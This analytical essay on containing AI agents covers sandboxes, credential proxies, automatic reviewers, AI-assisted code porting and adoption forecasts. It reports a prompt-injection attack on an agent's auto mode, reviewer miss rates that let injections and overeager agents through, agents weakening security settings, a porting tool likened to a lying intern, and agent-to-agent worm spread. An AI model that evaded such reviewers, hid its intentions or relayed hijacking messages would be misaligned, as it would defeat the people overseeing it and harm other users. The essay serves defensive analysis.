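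In November 2026 Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released three sandboxes that follow an "external" pattern, in which the agent runs outside the sandbox and the code it writes runs inside. Claude Code and Codex can both use them. The user can choose which hosts the code may contact, and the agent can use password-protected services without seeing the password.

Deno's hosted sandbox, introduced in February 2026, shows how this works:

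1. The user gives the sandbox service a secret key and names the host it is for.
2. Code inside the sandbox sees only a meaningless placeholder.
3. When the code sends a request to that host, a proxy outside replaces the placeholder with the real key.

An attacker who takes over the code can still misuse the service while the sandbox is running, but can't steal the key. Programs in other languages could also use the sandbox, so customers didn't have to adopt Deno's runtime. Deno's move to Cloudflare will close the hosting platform, so although the product is evidence that old software can be run inside a sandbox, it doesn't show that offering this guarantees a viable business.

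Vendors have their own reasons to contain agents on their servers. When Claude runs code in Anthropic's chat service, the code runs in a container that disappears after the session. Anthropic says the container protects its infrastructure and keeps customers apart. The company would bear much of the loss from a weak boundary, as a cloud company would. But Claude has no lasting workspace there and cannot reach the user's files, which limits what it can do.

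The few companies that supply the leading agents could put most users behind a boundary, as Apple and Google did on phones. But those companies are still competing for dominance, and Anderson expects vendors to impose few restrictions at that stage. Users can also run open models on their own computers with whatever permissions they like. App developers had to accept Apple's restrictions to reach iPhone users, but a user annoyed by an agent's restrictions can switch to another agent in an afternoon. Market concentration therefore helps containment most when agents run on the vendors' own servers.

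### Automatic review as a substitute

Containment has a commercial advantage that most earlier secure designs lacked, because it can replace approval prompts and let an agent work unattended. But automatic review offers the same benefit without requiring users to configure a boundary. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewer "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". The reviewer can take into account what the user wanted, which a sandbox cannot, but it will sometimes be wrong.

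In OpenAI's synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code or send data away. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 50% chance (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one past the reviewer. The real chance could be lower, because OpenAI stops a session after repeated refusals, or higher, because attackers can learn from their failures. The reviewer caught only 90.3% of cases in which the agent itself was overeager, such as by weakening security settings. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer guarantees nothing and would not stop a model that deliberately hid its intentions.

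Willison also describes an attack on Claude Code's auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported that it succeeded 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Rehberger recommended running unattended agents in a container, virtual machine or operating-system sandbox and keeping credentials out of their reach, and Willison agreed.

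Vendors can combine the two, as Codex does by reviewing only the requests that cross its sandbox. The danger is that buyers will see a reviewer that rarely interrupts and almost always decides correctly, and conclude that the sandbox adds nothing. They are unlikely to learn otherwise until an attack succeeds.

### What AI-assisted porting has achieved

CHERI's planned route to phones failed because adapting software took too much work. AI agents can now do some of that work, and the best-documented case is Bun, the JavaScript runtime that competed with Deno. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator, describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors, including use-after-free errors, which had repeatedly crashed Bun.

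The translation took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices, or 31 cents a line. Bun's creator thought three engineers would have needed about a year, and that in practice the team would have kept fixing the bugs instead. This is direct evidence that AI can make a change affordable when the cost of porting would otherwise have prevented it.

Bun had unusual advantages. Anthropic owns it, and its developers used a model that was not yet public. Its test suite made more than a million checks and worked with either language, so the agents could test whether each part of the translation behaved correctly. About 4% of the new code remained in sections marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler relaxes some of its checks.

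Other projects suggest that the method works beyond Bun. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a move to 800,000 lines of Rust that GitHub could not have afforded before agents. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Ladybird browser's developers used Claude Code and Codex to translate parts of its JavaScript engine. They started with fairly self-contained parts that had extensive tests, and a person directed the work.

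Checking the result can take much longer than producing it. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that Claude took about a week to write the core of a new version of the service customers use to access its models. Customers of a live service often depend on quirks that no test covers, so the engineers checked the new version against the old one. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that testing and human review took months. Organisations can add further delay. Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* advises customers that agents can finish such projects in months, but that the speed still depends on how the organisation manages the change.

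The evidence for capability hardware is thinner. *CHERI-PIT* (Musliner, 2026) presents a tool that uses language models to adapt C and C++ programs to CHERI, and reports "80-100% porting success" on large programs that include SQLite, PostgreSQL and the main version of Python. The presentation does not define success. It reports that thousands of compiler warnings fell to dozens or none within hours, but a program can compile without warnings and still fail when it runs. Musliner compares a second version of the tool, built from several agents, to "an optimistic intern that lies", although it handles changes that span files better than the first.

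Programs that run other programs are probably among the hardest to adapt, because they often handle pointers as ordinary numbers. *Pitfalls in VM Implementation on CHERI* (Liu, Yamazaki and Ugawa, 2026) describes problems in porting the standard Ruby runtime.

AI may also increase the demand for such hardware. The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* describes a flaw that a language model found and that CHERI made less dangerous. If models make bugs easy to find, a defence against a whole class of bugs becomes more valuable. The Alliance, a trade association that would gain from that conclusion, nevertheless says it is unclear whether AI has radically changed bug discovery.

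Easier porting weakens one of the main historical pressures against secure architectures, but its benefit to agent containment is limited. Translating Bun into Rust removed memory errors without restricting which files or networks Bun can use. Coarse sandboxes already need little porting. For finer permissions, much of the work is deciding what an agent should be allowed to do, such as whether it should email a supplier, and a test suite can't settle that. Easier switching also lets customers leave a restricted platform more readily if they find it annoying.

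### Whether containment would work

An agent can do harm without escaping its sandbox. It could spread a worm, for example, which is an attack that copies itself from one victim to the next. In a passage from *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that Willison quotes, Green (2026) argues that a worm needs only a message that hijacks an agent and an agent that will pass the message to another. Agents in separate sandboxes have already changed each other's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared store of software packages. Personal agents could spread these messages through email, Slack and shared documents. Nobody had seen such a worm outside tests when Green wrote.

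In this scenario every agent stays within its limits and uses only channels its owner has approved. Cutting off those channels would stop the worm, but a personal agent that cannot send messages is of little use.

Imperfect defences could still prevent an epidemic if enough agents have them. Suppose, using invented figures, that each hijacked agent sends the worm's message to 20 others and 10% of them obey it. Each hijacked agent then hijacks two more on average, and the worm spreads. If better defences reduce the share that obey to 2%, the average falls to 0.4 and the worm dies out.

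Protecting enough agents is an economic problem. An owner whose agent passes on a harmful message may lose nothing, because the damage happens to the next person, so the owner has little reason to pay for limits that would stop it. This externality affects AI agents more clearly than the other pressures that worked against earlier secure designs.

Capabilities would not remove the problem either. One commenter in the forum discussion *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, who spends most of each day advocating capabilities, agrees they can contain agents but doubts they solve language models' misbehaviour. An agent with a legitimate capability to send email can send a bad one. Anthropic says a growing share of the information agents use persists between sessions. If a hidden instruction gets into that memory, the agent will load it again each time it starts, even in a new container.

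Sources also disagree about how well existing boundaries contain agents. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the standard software behind its boundaries had been dependable and that the part that failed was a proxy it had written itself. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorsed a tester's later conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent skilled in hacking. Both could be right, because ordinary office agents seldom try to break out, but boundaries that contain today's agents may not contain more capable ones.

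### A forecast for each form of containment

These probabilities are judgements, because there are too few comparable cases to calculate them from. They are about whether the containment will be adopted, not whether it will stop attacks.

| Form | What would be true at the end of 2028 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted containers | Nearly all leading vendors' cloud agents run code in isolated containers or virtual machines | 95% |
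| Local sandboxes | Most leading coding agents for users' own computers have a sandbox turned on by default | 70% |
| Per-task capabilities | At least one leading general-purpose agent enforces separate permissions for each task by default | 20% |
| Refusal to build general agents | At least one leading developer has chosen to stop selling general-purpose agents | 5% |

Hosted containers most resemble cloud virtual machines, since both can run existing software and the vendor needs both to protect itself. But a rented server can do most of its work without connecting to other systems, while customers want an agent to reach their email, code and company records. Vendors will probably keep the container and keep adding connections to it. The design would then win in a weakened form, in which the agent could not damage the host but could do a good deal of harm through its owner's accounts.

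The closest precedent for local sandboxes is the Mac App Sandbox, which most developers left off when Apple did not require it. Users can likewise turn off most agents' sandboxes. But Mac developers gained little from sandboxing, whereas a sandboxed agent interrupts its user less often, and employers can make the sandbox compulsory. Windows S mode also suggests that most users may keep a restriction that is on by default. Only two of six coding agents had a sandbox on by default in early 2026, so the forecast requires more of them to adopt one. Europe's rule on secure default settings, due in December 2027, makes that more likely. The main reason it might not happen is automatic review.

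Per-task capabilities most resemble Java's Security Manager, which relied on developers to write detailed permissions that few wanted to maintain. But a language model can now write many of the rules, and checking them takes almost no time compared with the model's own work. If rule-writing keeps improving, the 20% estimate will prove too low.

Parts of the idea should spread sooner. Claude Cowork's virtual machine already gets a token with reduced permissions for each session, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own token. Banks and payment companies have good reason to go further, because they know which actions are dangerous and would pay for an agent's mistakes. This will be harder for general office agents, because their users ask for things nobody has written a rule about.

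Refusing to build general agents would be most like Windows RT, which gave up compatibility with existing programs in return for reliability and safety, and had to compete with ordinary PCs. A company that sold only tools would likewise have to compete with its rivals' agents, unless governments prohibited general agents. The analogy also fails for a system like Bengio's guard, which could succeed as an addition to agents. Narrow services and non-agentic reviewers may therefore sell well even if almost no company gives up agents to make them.
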